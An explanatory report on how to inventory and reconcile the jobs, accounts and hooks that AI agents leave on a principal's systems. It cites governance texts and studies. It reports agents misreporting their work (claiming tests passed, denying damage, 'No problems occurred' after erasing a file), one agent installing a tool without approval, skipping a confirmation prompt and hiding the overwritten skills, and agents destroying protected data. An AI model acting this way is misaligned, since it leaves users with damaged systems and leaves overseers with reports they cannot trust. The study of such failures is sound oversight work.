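Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a comparable document that it calls a constitution. thezvi contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be proactively transparent with its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) about its reasoning and the safety-relevant aspects of a situation. Claude should also not take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or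 would prohibit if asked.

Under this test, a prediction about what the principal wants counts, but only as a reason to hold back. The shop owner would probably have forbidden a program that overwrites her prices after the sale, but probably would not have cared about a cached file. The test could therefore separate harmful leftovers from trivial ones without requiring a message about each one. However, it applies to high-stakes actions, and a few wrong prices in a small shop may not qualify.

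Another passage in the constitution comes closer to the notice rule. If Claude notices that a process is continuing and no human is aware of it, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek a person's attention before going on. The passage would fit the nine-day relay between Ash and Flux, although those agents ran on another company's model. It would do less about the hourly job, because Claude isn't running when the job runs and so has no chance to notice it. The passage also only permits Claude to stop, whereas the notice rule would require removal.

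Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct of September 2026 addresses agents that expand their scope without authorization. Under that approach, the question is whether the shop owner's request for updated prices authorized the agent to open the supplier account. If it did not, telling her about the account on Friday would not supply the authorization missing on Monday.

### Proposals to ban self-replication

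The strictest language on approval appears in proposals about AI systems that copy themselves. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. They proposed in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The proposal covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

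The word "assistance" requires a person to take part in making the copy, a condition that neither notice nor approval would meet. An agent that got permission and then made the copy by itself would still violate the statement. The statement also covers what systems are able to do, so a developer could violate it by building a system that can copy itself unaided, even if the system never does.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. Unlike the Beijing statement, it does not also require human assistance.

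Neither proposal would cover the shop owner's leftover hourly job, account, hook and cached file, because none of them is a copy of the agent. Even a scheduled job that restarts the agent every morning doesn't create a new one. Both proposals would apply if the agent installed itself on a second computer so that the updates would continue when the laptop was off. A sentence in the closing message could be enough to let that copy stay under the notice rule, but not under the Beijing statement.

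*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, by Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), starts from the Beijing proposal and notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. It proposes four safeguards, rather than a definition of approval, for companies that use their own AI systems to do AI research. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate that work. They should have tools that detect internal agents seriously misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. They should quickly tell their home government if automated research produces or worsens potentially catastrophic risks. And if rapid self-improvement to dangerous capabilities becomes possible, their security should be strong enough to stop people and AI agents from stealing critical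 software.

Only one of these safeguards is a kind of notice, which the company gives to the government. The others would give the people in charge understanding, independent detection and secure systems. For the shop, the equivalent would be an owner who understands roughly what the hourly job does, and software that finds a running job whether or not the agent reported it.

### Incident definitions in state law

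New York came close to defining an AI incident by what the user had asked for. The RAISE Act, which covers the most capable AI models, requires developers to report safety incidents. In the text that legislators passed in June 2025, these included a model autonomously engaging in behaviour other than at the request of a user. The hourly job on Saturday could meet that description whether or not the shop owner knew about it, since she had asked for updates only until Friday.

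The clause applied only if the behaviour gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which the bill set at at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A spreadsheet with the wrong prices falls far below that threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, a California law on the same subject.

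California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition does not refer to the user's request, and only the deception case depends on what people know, specifically the developer's staff. An agent that hid a scheduled job from the shop owner would not meet the definition by doing so.

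## What should an inventory of agent-created artifacts record?

None of these published rules specifies what a list of leftover artifacts should contain. An inventory is the standing record of all the artifacts that agents have left in a principal's systems, and it combines the manifests for individual tasks with the results of independent scans. Each entry should let someone who wasn't present for the agent's work find the artifact, decide whether it should still exist, and remove it without breaking something else.

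### Thirteen fields

Each entry should start with an identifier, because names and descriptions repeat. In the DN42 case, each new deployment of one template created another set of servers from the same description, and nobody could tell the copies apart without a separate ID for each. The ID must refer to the artifact itself, not to a wrapper around it. Li and colleagues found that some command-line agents used IDs that referred to the wrapper.

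The type and location determine how someone would look for the artifact, since a list of running programs shows neither hooks nor outside accounts.

Each entry should record the agent that created the artifact and the task it was created for, so that the artifact can be linked to everything else the agent built for the same request. The entry should also name the principal, who can decide whether the artifact stays, and the person who gave the instruction, who may be someone else. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, the agent Ash ran two endless scripts on its owner's server at a non-owner's request.

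*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the instruction source in its record of work that passes through several agents. In its example, a department agent asks for another agent to be given a refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000. The record includes this request and the result of the permission check, which granted neither the tool nor the payment right because the department agent had no payment right to pass on. It lists the instruction source as "retrieved content", meaning material an agent had looked up. A reviewer can learn this from the record without reading three agents' transcripts.

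The inventory should state each artifact's purpose in one line of plain words. OpenClaw already does something similar when a person keeps requesting the same job and the agent offers to schedule it. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent describes the plan in an ordinary sentence, such as a promise to post a summary of the night's news at seven each weekday morning. The person then confirms that sentence instead of scheduler code.

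A purpose line is still only the agent's own account. According to *AI Identity* (2026), provenance can establish where an agent came from but not whether its behaviour fits the principal's intent. Keeping the principal's original words next to the agent's summary would help, because the summary might omit a detail such as "until Friday" in the shop owner's request.

The trigger is the event that starts the artifact, such as the turn of the hour or the opening of a spreadsheet. The reach field lists what the artifact can read, change or spend. Records of past behaviour usually cover less. The record proposed in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) captures the documents that entered an agent's context, not everything the agent could have looked up. That suits explaining a past decision, but a leftover artifact will keep acting, so its entry has to include what it could do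 next.

The credential field should contain the name of the key or token and where the agent saved it, but never the secret itself. Otherwise anyone who obtained the inventory could use every account in it. The cost field should give a rate, such as dollars per hour or tokens per run, because a total to date is little help in predicting later costs. In the DN42 case, the recorded hourly rate could have doubled with the second deployment, before any charge reached the operator's card.

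The expiry date should come from the request, so the shop owner's entries would all expire on Friday. Unlike the latest time in OpenAI's scope record, this date applies to what the agent builds.

Removal instructions have to be specific enough for a nephew who knows computers but has never seen this setup. They also have to account for what depends on the artifact, because deleting the hourly job alone left the hook copying old prices. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of history. Prompt lineage covers the text that led to a model's response, execution lineage covers the computation that ran, and artifact lineage covers what exists now, what it replaced and what depends on it. A full transcript of Monday's conversation would supply the prompts, but a reader would still have to work out that the hook needs the cached file.

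### The shop owner's manifest

This manifest is complete for the four leftovers, assuming the supplier charges nothing for an account. It lists the account and its token as one entry because one visit to the supplier's site can end both.

| Field | Hourly job | Supplier account and token | Spreadsheet hook | Cached price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | sale-1 | sale-2 | sale-3 | sale-4 |
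| Type | Scheduled job | Account and credential | Hook | File |
| Location | Scheduler on the shop's laptop | Supplier's website; token in a file on the laptop | Inside the stock spreadsheet | Agent's folder on the laptop |
| Agent and task | Shop's agent, task "sale" | Shop's agent, task "sale" | Shop's agent, task "sale" | Shop's agent, task "sale" |
| Principal | Shop owner | Shop owner | Shop owner | Shop owner |
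| Purpose | Matches stock prices to the supplier's until the sale ends | Lets the hourly job download the price list | Fills in the latest prices between hourly runs | Keeps the last downloaded prices for the hook |
| Trigger | Every hour | None; the hourly job uses it | Opening the spreadsheet | None; the hourly job rewrites it |
| Reach | Reads the supplier's prices; overwrites prices in the spreadsheet, including typed ones | Token reads price data only; the login controls the account | Overwrites prices in the spreadsheet | None |
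| Credential | Token in sale-2 | Shop's email address and password | None | None |
| Cost | No fee; no model use | No fee | None | A little disk space |
| Expiry | Friday, end of sale | Friday, end of sale; the site sets no end date for the account | Friday, end of sale | Friday, end of sale |
| How to remove | Delete the scheduler entry, after sale-3 | Sign in, cancel the token, close the account; do this last | Delete it from the spreadsheet; do this first | Delete the file, after sale-1 |
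| What depends on it | sale-4, which goes out of date without it | sale-1 | None | sale-3 |

The last row gives the order of removal. If someone deleted the cached file while the hourly job was still running, the next run would create it again. The token has only read scope, so closing the account requires the password. If the agent recorded only the token, the shop would have an account that nobody could easily close.

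The entry on what the hourly job affects would have mattered most to the shop owner on Saturday, when the prices she had typed in vanished. It is also one of the hardest to fill in, because the agent has to work out how the job will affect other people's changes.

### Tags that the platform assigns

A manifest helps only if someone can match its entries to the real objects. A provenance tag makes this possible with a label on the object itself that names the agent that made it, the task and the principal.

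When the shop owner makes her request on Monday, the agent platform (the software that runs the model and carries out its actions) issues the task ID "sale" and stores it with her name, the agent's identity and her original words. When the model asks for a scheduler entry, the platform creates it, attaches the ID in the same operation and adds a line to the inventory. It does the same for the file and the hook. On Friday, a single query for "sale" returns every object the platform tagged with that ID, even those no longer in the agent's context.

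An agent that had to add the tags itself at the end could easily miss some. The session might crash first, or the shop owner might close the window. Agent software also tends to summarise the early part of a long session to save space, and the summary may omit an artifact from Monday. An attacker who had hijacked the agent would also have reason to make it leave the tag off.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant shaped by the same concern. The assistant runs on a scientist's own computer, and its agent can write files, run commands and keep a notebook, but has no tool that writes to the provenance log. The application monitors the agent's actions and logs each one with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written. Each entry includes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if even one character of the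 file changes.

Every link between an action and a file also has a label. "Observed" means the application detected the link, for instance because the tool named the file. When a command runs a script, the application can't tell from the command which files will change, so it compares the folder before and after. It labels any change it finds this way "observed", or "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have caused it. A link based only on the model's claim is labelled "declared", and the application never upgrades that label.

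The same labels would suit a manifest. The shop owner could see that the platform observed the scheduler entry, while the agent declared the purpose line. But the log tracks files in the project's own folder, so it would not track a website account in the same way.

Brueckner and colleagues also provide some evidence that agents don't reliably write such lists unprompted. In July 2026 they gave twenty research tasks to their own system and two commercial platforms, Claude Science and Biomni Lab, and automatically checked the contents of all sixty sets of results. Lists of files with fingerprints were rare on all three. Every set from their own system included a record of the software environment, and none from Claude Science did, although both ran Claude Opus 4.8.

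The difference must therefore come largely from the software around the model. The company tested its own product, which is a reason for caution, but the checks were yes-or-no and required no judgement. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Science keeps the code and environment behind each figure inside the application, so the test shows only what the platform handed over, not everything it recorded.

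### Creator tags in cloud services

Cloud providers have attached such labels for years, mainly to explain bills. AWS has a tag named createdBy, which contains the type of account and either an account number or the access key used to make the resource. It may also include a user name or session name. Customers can't edit or delete this tag, but they can attach up to 50 of their own to a resource, according to AWS's *Tagging your Amazon resources*. A platform could use one of these for the task ID, but an agent with permission to edit tags could change or remove it.

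The automatic tag has many gaps. The holder of the organisation's management account has to switch it on, and AWS doesn't tag resources created before then. It works in 14 regions, for a fixed list of services, and only on a "best-effort basis". It appears only in the billing console and reports, so an administrator looking at a server elsewhere in AWS would not see it. In the DN42 case, the tag could have covered the template's deployments, servers and load balancers, but not the functions, which aren't on the list of services.

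The tag also identifies a login rather than a task, so if the DN42 operator and the agent used the same key, their servers would have the same tag. A platform could avoid this by opening a separate AWS session for each task and putting the task ID in the session's name.

A method on the AWS Security Blog covers some of the missing information with a small program that reads each creation event from AWS's activity log. The program extracts the resource's ID and the user's identity, then tags the resource with its owner and the owner's ID. Administrators can then look up what one user created, or restrict actions by tag. The program needs no help from the creator, but it adds the tags after the resource exists, so a failure in between would leave the resource untagged.

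Other providers have made creator tags automatic. Oracle's *Tag defaults automatically added to root compartment* (2019) announced that, by default in customer accounts opened after 17 December 2019, all resources would get a tag with the creator's name and the creation date. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview of createdby tags* describes a similar system tag, with different formats for the main account, its users and temporary roles.

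A provenance tag needs to identify both the agent and the person it works for. Oracle's tag identifies the creator as a "principal", meaning the login that made the request. The tag therefore leaves out the agent when it borrows its owner's login, and the owner when the agent has its own.

### When one artifact creates another

Artifacts can create more artifacts after the agent has finished. The shop owner's job writes a new cached file every hour with no model involved. If only the job were tagged, a query for "sale" would miss these files. Anything a tagged artifact creates should therefore have the same task ID and the identifier of the artifact that directly created it.

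Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, already works much like this. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains that an object can have a field naming its owner, separate from the labels people use to group objects. Labels help people find related objects, while the owner field helps determine what should be deleted when another object is. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, deleting an owner also deletes its dependents by default, but the person deleting it can choose to have the dependents removed first or to keep them as "orphans".

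The owner field also has limits that would matter for agents. An owner must be in the same namespace (a partition of the system) as its dependent, unless the owner belongs to the system as a whole. Kubernetes treats an owner in another namespace as absent and may delete the dependent once it has confirmed that no owner exists, so a mistaken reference can lead it to delete something people still need.

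References also get lost. Cluster API's *Owner References*, the documentation for a tool that manages Kubernetes clusters, recommends creating every object with an owner reference so that no objects leak. It also recommends restoring lost references, because some other tools delete them.

The hourly job created the cached file, but the agent created the hook that reads it. Deleting the job and everything it made would have removed the file and spared the shop owner the old prices, but it would have left the hook behind with nothing to copy. The manifest therefore needs to record both the parent of each artifact and whatever depends on it.

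The PROV data model, a standard vocabulary for provenance from the web standards body W3C, has separate terms for the activity that generated an item and the source it derives from. *NovaFabric* (2026) maps its records of agent runs onto these terms, which suggests that a manifest wouldn't need a new vocabulary.

### State files, commit lines and things that take no tag

Infrastructure tools such as Terraform, which build cloud resources from a written description, keep a state file. The file links each item in the description to the resource the tool created for it, so one command can remove them all. This comes close to an automatically maintained manifest, but it covers only resources managed through the tool, so it would omit a server that an agent started directly.

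Code has a weaker equivalent, a line that some coding agents add to each commit message (the note attached to a saved set of changes to a program) to name the agent as co-author. The line is ordinary text that whoever makes the commit can leave out, and it normally doesn't include the task or the principal.

Other artifacts can't be tagged. The supplier's site has no field where the shop can write "sale", and in the supplier's records the agent's account looks like any other customer's. The platform can tag a memory file but not a single line in it. The agent can't recall an email it has sent, so the entry under "how to remove" should say that nobody can remove it.

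For these artifacts, the inventory entry is the only link between the object and the task. The platform can still create the entry itself by requiring agents to keep passwords and tokens in a store it controls and adding an entry whenever a new credential arrives. It could also give the agent a different email address for each task, so an account's login would show which task opened it. Neither method would catch an account the agent opened and never saved a password for.

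### What OpenClaw already records

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied what OpenClaw leaves on disk, as investigators would after an incident. They installed a February 2026 version on a Linux virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action to see which files had changed. They also read the source code. Several of the records they found could supply parts of a manifest.

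| OpenClaw record | What it contains | Manifest fields it could help fill |
|---|---|---|
| Job definitions | Schedule, how the job runs, what it should do, current state | Identifier, type, trigger, purpose |
| Job run logs | Time and outcome of each run | None directly, but they show whether a job is active |
| Sub-agent register | Which sub-agent ran, for which task, start and end times | Agent and task |
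| Session transcripts | Messages; each tool call with its inputs and result; token counts and costs | Agent and task, location, purpose, cost |
| Credential files | Keys and tokens for model providers and messaging services | Credential, in part |

These records have no equivalent of removal instructions or a list of what depends on each artifact, and a recurring job's definition has no evident field for an end date. The credential files cover the services that OpenClaw itself connects to. If an agent signed up at a supplier's site, the token for that account would be wherever the agent had saved it.

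Investigators would find reach the hardest field to reconstruct. OpenClaw keeps its permission settings in a configuration file, with some earlier versions as backups, but Gruber and Hilgert found that it doesn't explicitly log which capabilities the agent had at a given moment. So the platform would have to record an artifact's reach when the agent creates it.

Sub-agents make it harder to identify the principal. When OpenClaw's main agent hands work to a sub-agent, the main agent's instructions appear in the sub-agent's transcript under the role "user". Software that filled the principal field by copying that role would record an AI agent's instruction as a person's. The platform could still trace the work back, because the main agent's transcript contains the call that started the sub-agent, and a separate session index may list the parent.

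Some records also disappear quickly. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw may remove a sub-agent's entry from the register as soon as the work ends or keep it briefly, by default until 60 minutes after creation. It deletes its general log files after 24 hours. Transcripts last longer. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file and removes it from the index. Gruber and Hilgert didn't test whether the evidence survives over long periods.

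The same request can leave different artifacts. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent could either create a scheduled job or add a line to its HEARTBEAT.md checklist, depending on the context the model received. An inventory that read only the list of scheduled jobs would sometimes miss the reminder, although the user would notice no difference between the two.

OpenClaw has since replaced the separate files with a single database for job definitions and run history, according to its *Manage automations*. A job keeps its record of who created it even when an administrator later manages it. The summary the agent can request includes the agent responsible for running each job, or an empty value if OpenClaw can't determine one. The basic list command shows only enabled jobs, so a disabled job is easy to overlook. OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for seven days. If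 the shop owner's job had been an OpenClaw automation and her nephew had deleted it on that Saturday, by November she would find no record of the runs that changed her prices.

The current version of OpenClaw also disables every job bound to a session when someone archives that session. The jobs remain in place but stop running, and restoring the session doesn't restart them. This resembles a query by task ID, except that it covers only OpenClaw's own jobs.

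OpenClaw's *Background tasks* describes a shared ledger for different kinds of work, including sub-agents, scheduled runs and operations started from the command line, but not heartbeat checks. Another page of the OpenClaw documentation lists this ledger among the features that the project has removed, so each part of the software now tracks its own work.

All these records miss jobs that an agent schedules outside its own framework. Suppose the shop owner's agent ran on OpenClaw and used an ordinary command to add the hourly job to the laptop's own scheduler. OpenClaw's job list would not include it, and the only trace in OpenClaw's files would be the command itself, somewhere in the transcript of the week's session.

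## How can anyone tell whether the inventory is complete?

The shop owner can't tell by reading an inventory whether it omits something, such as her hourly job, because a missing entry leaves no visible gap. Someone has to compare the inventory with what is on the machine.

An agent's own manifest is weak evidence that nothing is missing. The agent may not notice that a command it ran created something, may later lose track of something it had noticed, or may report work it never did.

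Even a careful agent would often produce an incomplete manifest. Suppose a task leaves 20 artifacts and the agent declares each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the manifest includes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so almost two manifests in three would omit something. To produce a complete manifest 95% of the time, the agent would have to declare each artifact with a probability of about 0.997.

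The 0.95 and the independence are both assumptions. If a session crashes before the agent writes its manifest, all the entries go missing together. Complete manifests are more common when omissions cluster this way. An agent that always declared either everything or nothing would, with the same average, produce a complete manifest 95% of the time.

### What agents report about their own work

The most detailed comparison of agents' reports with their actions comes from programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the logs that the agent software keeps automatically. In the 5,115 real sessions where this was possible, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims.

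The measure counts all actions alike, including those that leave nothing behind, such as reading a file. A message could skip most actions and still name every artifact, so the measure doesn't show that agents omit ten artifacts out of eleven.

The messages also drifted towards the agent's plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of action types in the plan, the log and the final message. When the agent followed its plan, the message resembled the log. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). If the shop owner's agent had planned on Monday to delete the job on Friday and then didn't, its closing message might still report the deletion. However, the study measured how similar the sequences were and did not establish that the messages were false.

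It also includes a direct check of 99 claims, in which a human coder found an action in the log to support only 36. One agent had reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running the tests. The sample deliberately mixed claims that an AI model had judged in different ways, so the results don't give a general rate of false claims. The AI model had accepted about two thirds of the 99, including 37 that the human coder rejected.

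Asking another AI to read the manifest is a poor check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied test tasks where the final state of the system shows whether the agent succeeded. In settings where only the agent could change anything, agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of failed attempts, compared with 3% in a telecom setting where the user could act too. Five AI judges were tested with several kinds of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 at detecting these false claims, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple program based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

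Sometimes an agent leaves no report at all. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models tasks containing traps, such as cleaning up a test area next to live data. They measured damage by comparing the database before and after each trial, without relying on the agent's account. In at least one in five of the trials where agents caused damage, they left no usable report, usually because they had used up their 15 turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, they missed or denied the change. Larger models may do better, but any agent that leaves its manifest until last can run out of time before writing it.

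An agent's claim to have removed something needs checking too. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that reported deleting confidential information while the data remained accessible. An agent that tells the shop owner it has cancelled the supplier token could be wrong in the same way.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked more broadly at whether agents know what they have done. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking permission. They collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. The reports covered 13 agent frameworks, and the researchers excluded cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, was the source of 205 reports, and the rest came from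 social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved agents writing to or overwriting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project folder, where a scan of that folder alone would miss it.

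An earlier version of the paper breaks down how the agents reacted in the 152 reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine this. In 68% of them, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it did what the study calls lying, for example by inventing test results or claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

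Zhong and colleagues conclude that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command does to files. An agent sees the text a command prints, which may not mention everything the command changed. In their example, an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious component, whose script reads the user's private key and changes the command-line settings. The permission prompt shows only a routine build command. Even an honest agent would leave the key access and the settings change out of its manifest.

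These percentages come from complaints, so they can't show how often agents misreport in ordinary use. People rarely report things they never notice, yet among the reports where the user's awareness was known, the user realised only later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its work. The label "lied" also implies an intent that a public complaint can't establish.

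Leftovers are probably harder to notice than the deleted files that dominate such reports, because an unused token changes nothing the owner looks at. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

### Eleven commands with hidden effects

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether agents do better when a separate system reports what changed. They built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the disk that holds all changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and can restore an earlier state.

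Researchers set up 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines of code and asked agents to run an ordinary command in each, such as cleaning up build files or checking code style. Every command also did something destructive. In three projects, a readable script contained the hidden effect, and in three more, a build file called such a script. Two projects hid the effect behind at least three steps, and three used compiled programs without their source code.

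Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it took the compiled program apart, found the problem and asked the user. Copilot also failed ten, while Gemini failed nine and could not run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user for permission to run each command outside its sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. Zhong and colleagues didn't count this as preventing the harm because the request showed only the command, not its hidden effect.

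With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks, using the same model and no extra instruction to look for harm. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. One script copied a program's source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted this and treated it as normal. The staging area still held those changes, so a user could have rejected them.

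The agent was therefore much better at judging a list of changes than at predicting them. The experiment was small, and its designers tested their own system with only one agent. It also covered damaged files, not leftover jobs or accounts. However, their illustration of the user's review screen includes a script that renames itself to a file that runs whenever a terminal opens, which is a kind of hook. The three accepted changes show that even a complete list of effects does not identify the ones the user wanted.

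### An installation that nobody had approved

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes what happened when people and agents in a University of Cincinnati research group checked only part of a system. The group used six AI agents. The main one ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an oversight agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The head of the laboratory shared information about a command-line tool, and the main agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected, the head agreed to wait, and the oversight agent told the main agent to stand down. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem in the laboratory's systems, and the head replied "continué", which he used to mean "keep talking". The main agent wrote "with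 your approval, I will proceed to install" and ran the first command in the same turn.

That command stopped at a confirmation prompt. The agent ran it again with an option that skips the prompt, which added 107 skills and overwrote the index of the laboratory's own skills. It then installed a package for the whole machine and tried to install another with administrator rights, which the system refused. About 12 minutes after forwarding the thread, the head asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop.

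About 18 hours later, the agent reported to the oversight agent that the process had failed because a component was missing. It described the refusal of administrator rights as a problem to solve. It did not mention the 107 skills, the overwritten index or the package it had installed. When the head later questioned it in a structured way, the agent described the event as a violation of its instructions.

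| | Before | After the installation | After the first clean-up (18 hours) | After the full review (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill directories | 17 | 124 | 124 | 17 |
| Skill index | 17 original skills | 107 new skills, no originals | 107 new skills, no originals | 17 original skills |
| Package for the whole machine | Absent | Installed | Removed | Absent |

The oversight agent found the package during a routine review and removed it, but it missed the 107 skill directories and the corrupted index, which a full review found three days after the incident. The platform could still have loaded those skills. The oversight agent used a different model, had not seen the forwarded thread and read the raw data instead of the main agent's summaries, but it checked only packages. Counting the skill directories would have revealed the extra 107, since there were 124 and originally only 17.

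This is a single case from a system with few restrictions, and one of the two authors built the system and took part in the incident. The logs support the sequence of events, but the case can't show how often such clean-ups fail. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that every post-incident review compare the files and indexes with their earlier state.

### Reconciliation

Reconciliation applies that comparison to every task. It has four steps:

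1. Before the agent starts, the platform records the state of the machine, including its files, scheduled jobs, hooks, installed packages, user accounts and stored credentials.
2. When the task ends, the platform makes the same record again.
3. It lists everything that is new or different and subtracts what the manifest declares.
4. A person, or a program that did not do the work, investigates whatever remains.

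The undeclared changes are (after − before) − declared. The opposite subtraction is also useful, because if the manifest declares something missing from the second record, the agent may have reported work it never did, or the artifact may be somewhere the scan can't reach.

The agent must not be able to alter the first record. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, isn't enough. Zhong and colleagues point out that it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can overwrite. Git also doesn't track files outside the project.

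The scan itself needs testing. Before their experiment, Kaya and colleagues deliberately damaged each database to confirm that their comparison detected the change. A platform could likewise plant a harmless scheduled job on a laptop and see whether the scan reports it.

### The shop owner's laptop

Suppose the platform records the state of the shop owner's laptop on Monday and again on Friday afternoon. The agent's manifest lists the hourly job, the supplier account with its token, and the cached price list, but omits the hook.

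| Object on the laptop | Monday | Friday | In the manifest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup job | Present | Unchanged | No | Ignore |
| Hourly price job | Absent | Present | Yes | Match |
| File containing the token | Absent | Present | Yes | Match |
| Cached price list | Absent | Present | Yes | Match |
| Hook in the stock spreadsheet | Absent | Present | No | Investigate |
| Invoice for new shelves | Absent | Present | No | Investigate |
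| Web browser | Old version | New version | No | Investigate |

The shop owner remembers saving the invoice, and the browser's update history shows that it updated itself. The platform's log shows that the agent added the hook during the task "sale". Reconciliation has reduced a week's changes to one undeclared artifact, but someone still had to explain the other two changes, and a busier machine could have hundreds to explain.

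The scan has to check the spreadsheet's contents to find the hook, because a fingerprint of the whole file changes every time the hourly job updates the prices.

The manifest lists the supplier account, but the account isn't on the laptop, so the scan there finds only the token. Someone has to sign in to the supplier's site to confirm that the account exists and see what it can do.

### What the comparison misses

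If the agent had also opened an account at a second supplier and saved nothing on the laptop, both records would look the same. The shop owner might find a confirmation email, or the platform might have a log of the sites the agent visited. Without such a trace, the comparison can't reveal the account.

Restoring a machine from a backup has a similar limit. In a separate experiment without AI models, Kaya and colleagues applied typical mistakes to four database systems and restored the data from backups. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restoration because the backup covered only the application's databases. So the shop owner could recover every price in her spreadsheet and still have an account she doesn't know about.

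A scan also can't find anything created after it runs. The platform would need to scan again later, because the hourly job may create new files and a sub-agent that outlives its parent may still be working. The first record has a related weakness, since everything already on the machine counts as normal. If an agent left a job behind in March, a record made in June would include it, and every later comparison would miss it. The first reconciliation on any machine should therefore start with a full inventory.

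On shared systems, it is hard to tell who made each change. If 30 people use one cloud account, comparing Monday's state with Friday's shows all their changes along with the agent's. Zhong and colleagues note that ordinary snapshots combine everyone's changes, and that rolling back a whole disk can discard a user's own work. YoloFS avoids this by running the agent's commands through its own layer, so it can link each change to a session. But the computer's scheduler would start the hourly job outside that layer, so the job's later changes would look like anyone else's.

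### Remove it, or investigate first?

When reconciliation finds an undeclared artifact, a strict policy would treat it as unsupervised and remove it. A more cautious policy would leave it in place until someone finds out what it does.

Leaving an unwanted artifact in place can be expensive, as the DN42 bill showed, but removing it can do more harm if it is the only copy of something.

Kaya and colleagues tested an instruction that closely resembles the strict policy. They told agents that an application used only five named tables and to "Remove anything else", but the list left out a backup copy of the orders. On three of the database systems, agents followed the instruction literally and destroyed protected records in that backup in 81 to 83% of trials because the list was incomplete. A policy of removing everything undeclared also depends on a complete manifest. If agents declare each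 of 20 artifacts with a probability of 0.95, the policy would remove one artifact per task on average, and the principal would need some of the removed artifacts.

The agent should not decide alone which objects to remove. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code.

Whether to remove an artifact before investigating it depends on the probability *p* that it is unwanted, the harm *H* from leaving an unwanted one in place during the investigation, and the harm *L* from removing one that somebody needs. Removing it first makes sense when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *H*).

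Suppose the shop owner would spend 240 minutes correcting prices if the hook is unwanted and stays in place, but 10 minutes rebuilding it if it is removed by mistake. Removing it is worthwhile if the probability that it is unwanted exceeds 10/250, or 4%. Now suppose the scan finds an unknown file that would take 2,400 minutes to recreate, but would waste only one minute if it is unwanted and left alone. Removing that file is worthwhile only if the probability that it is unwanted is above 99.9%.

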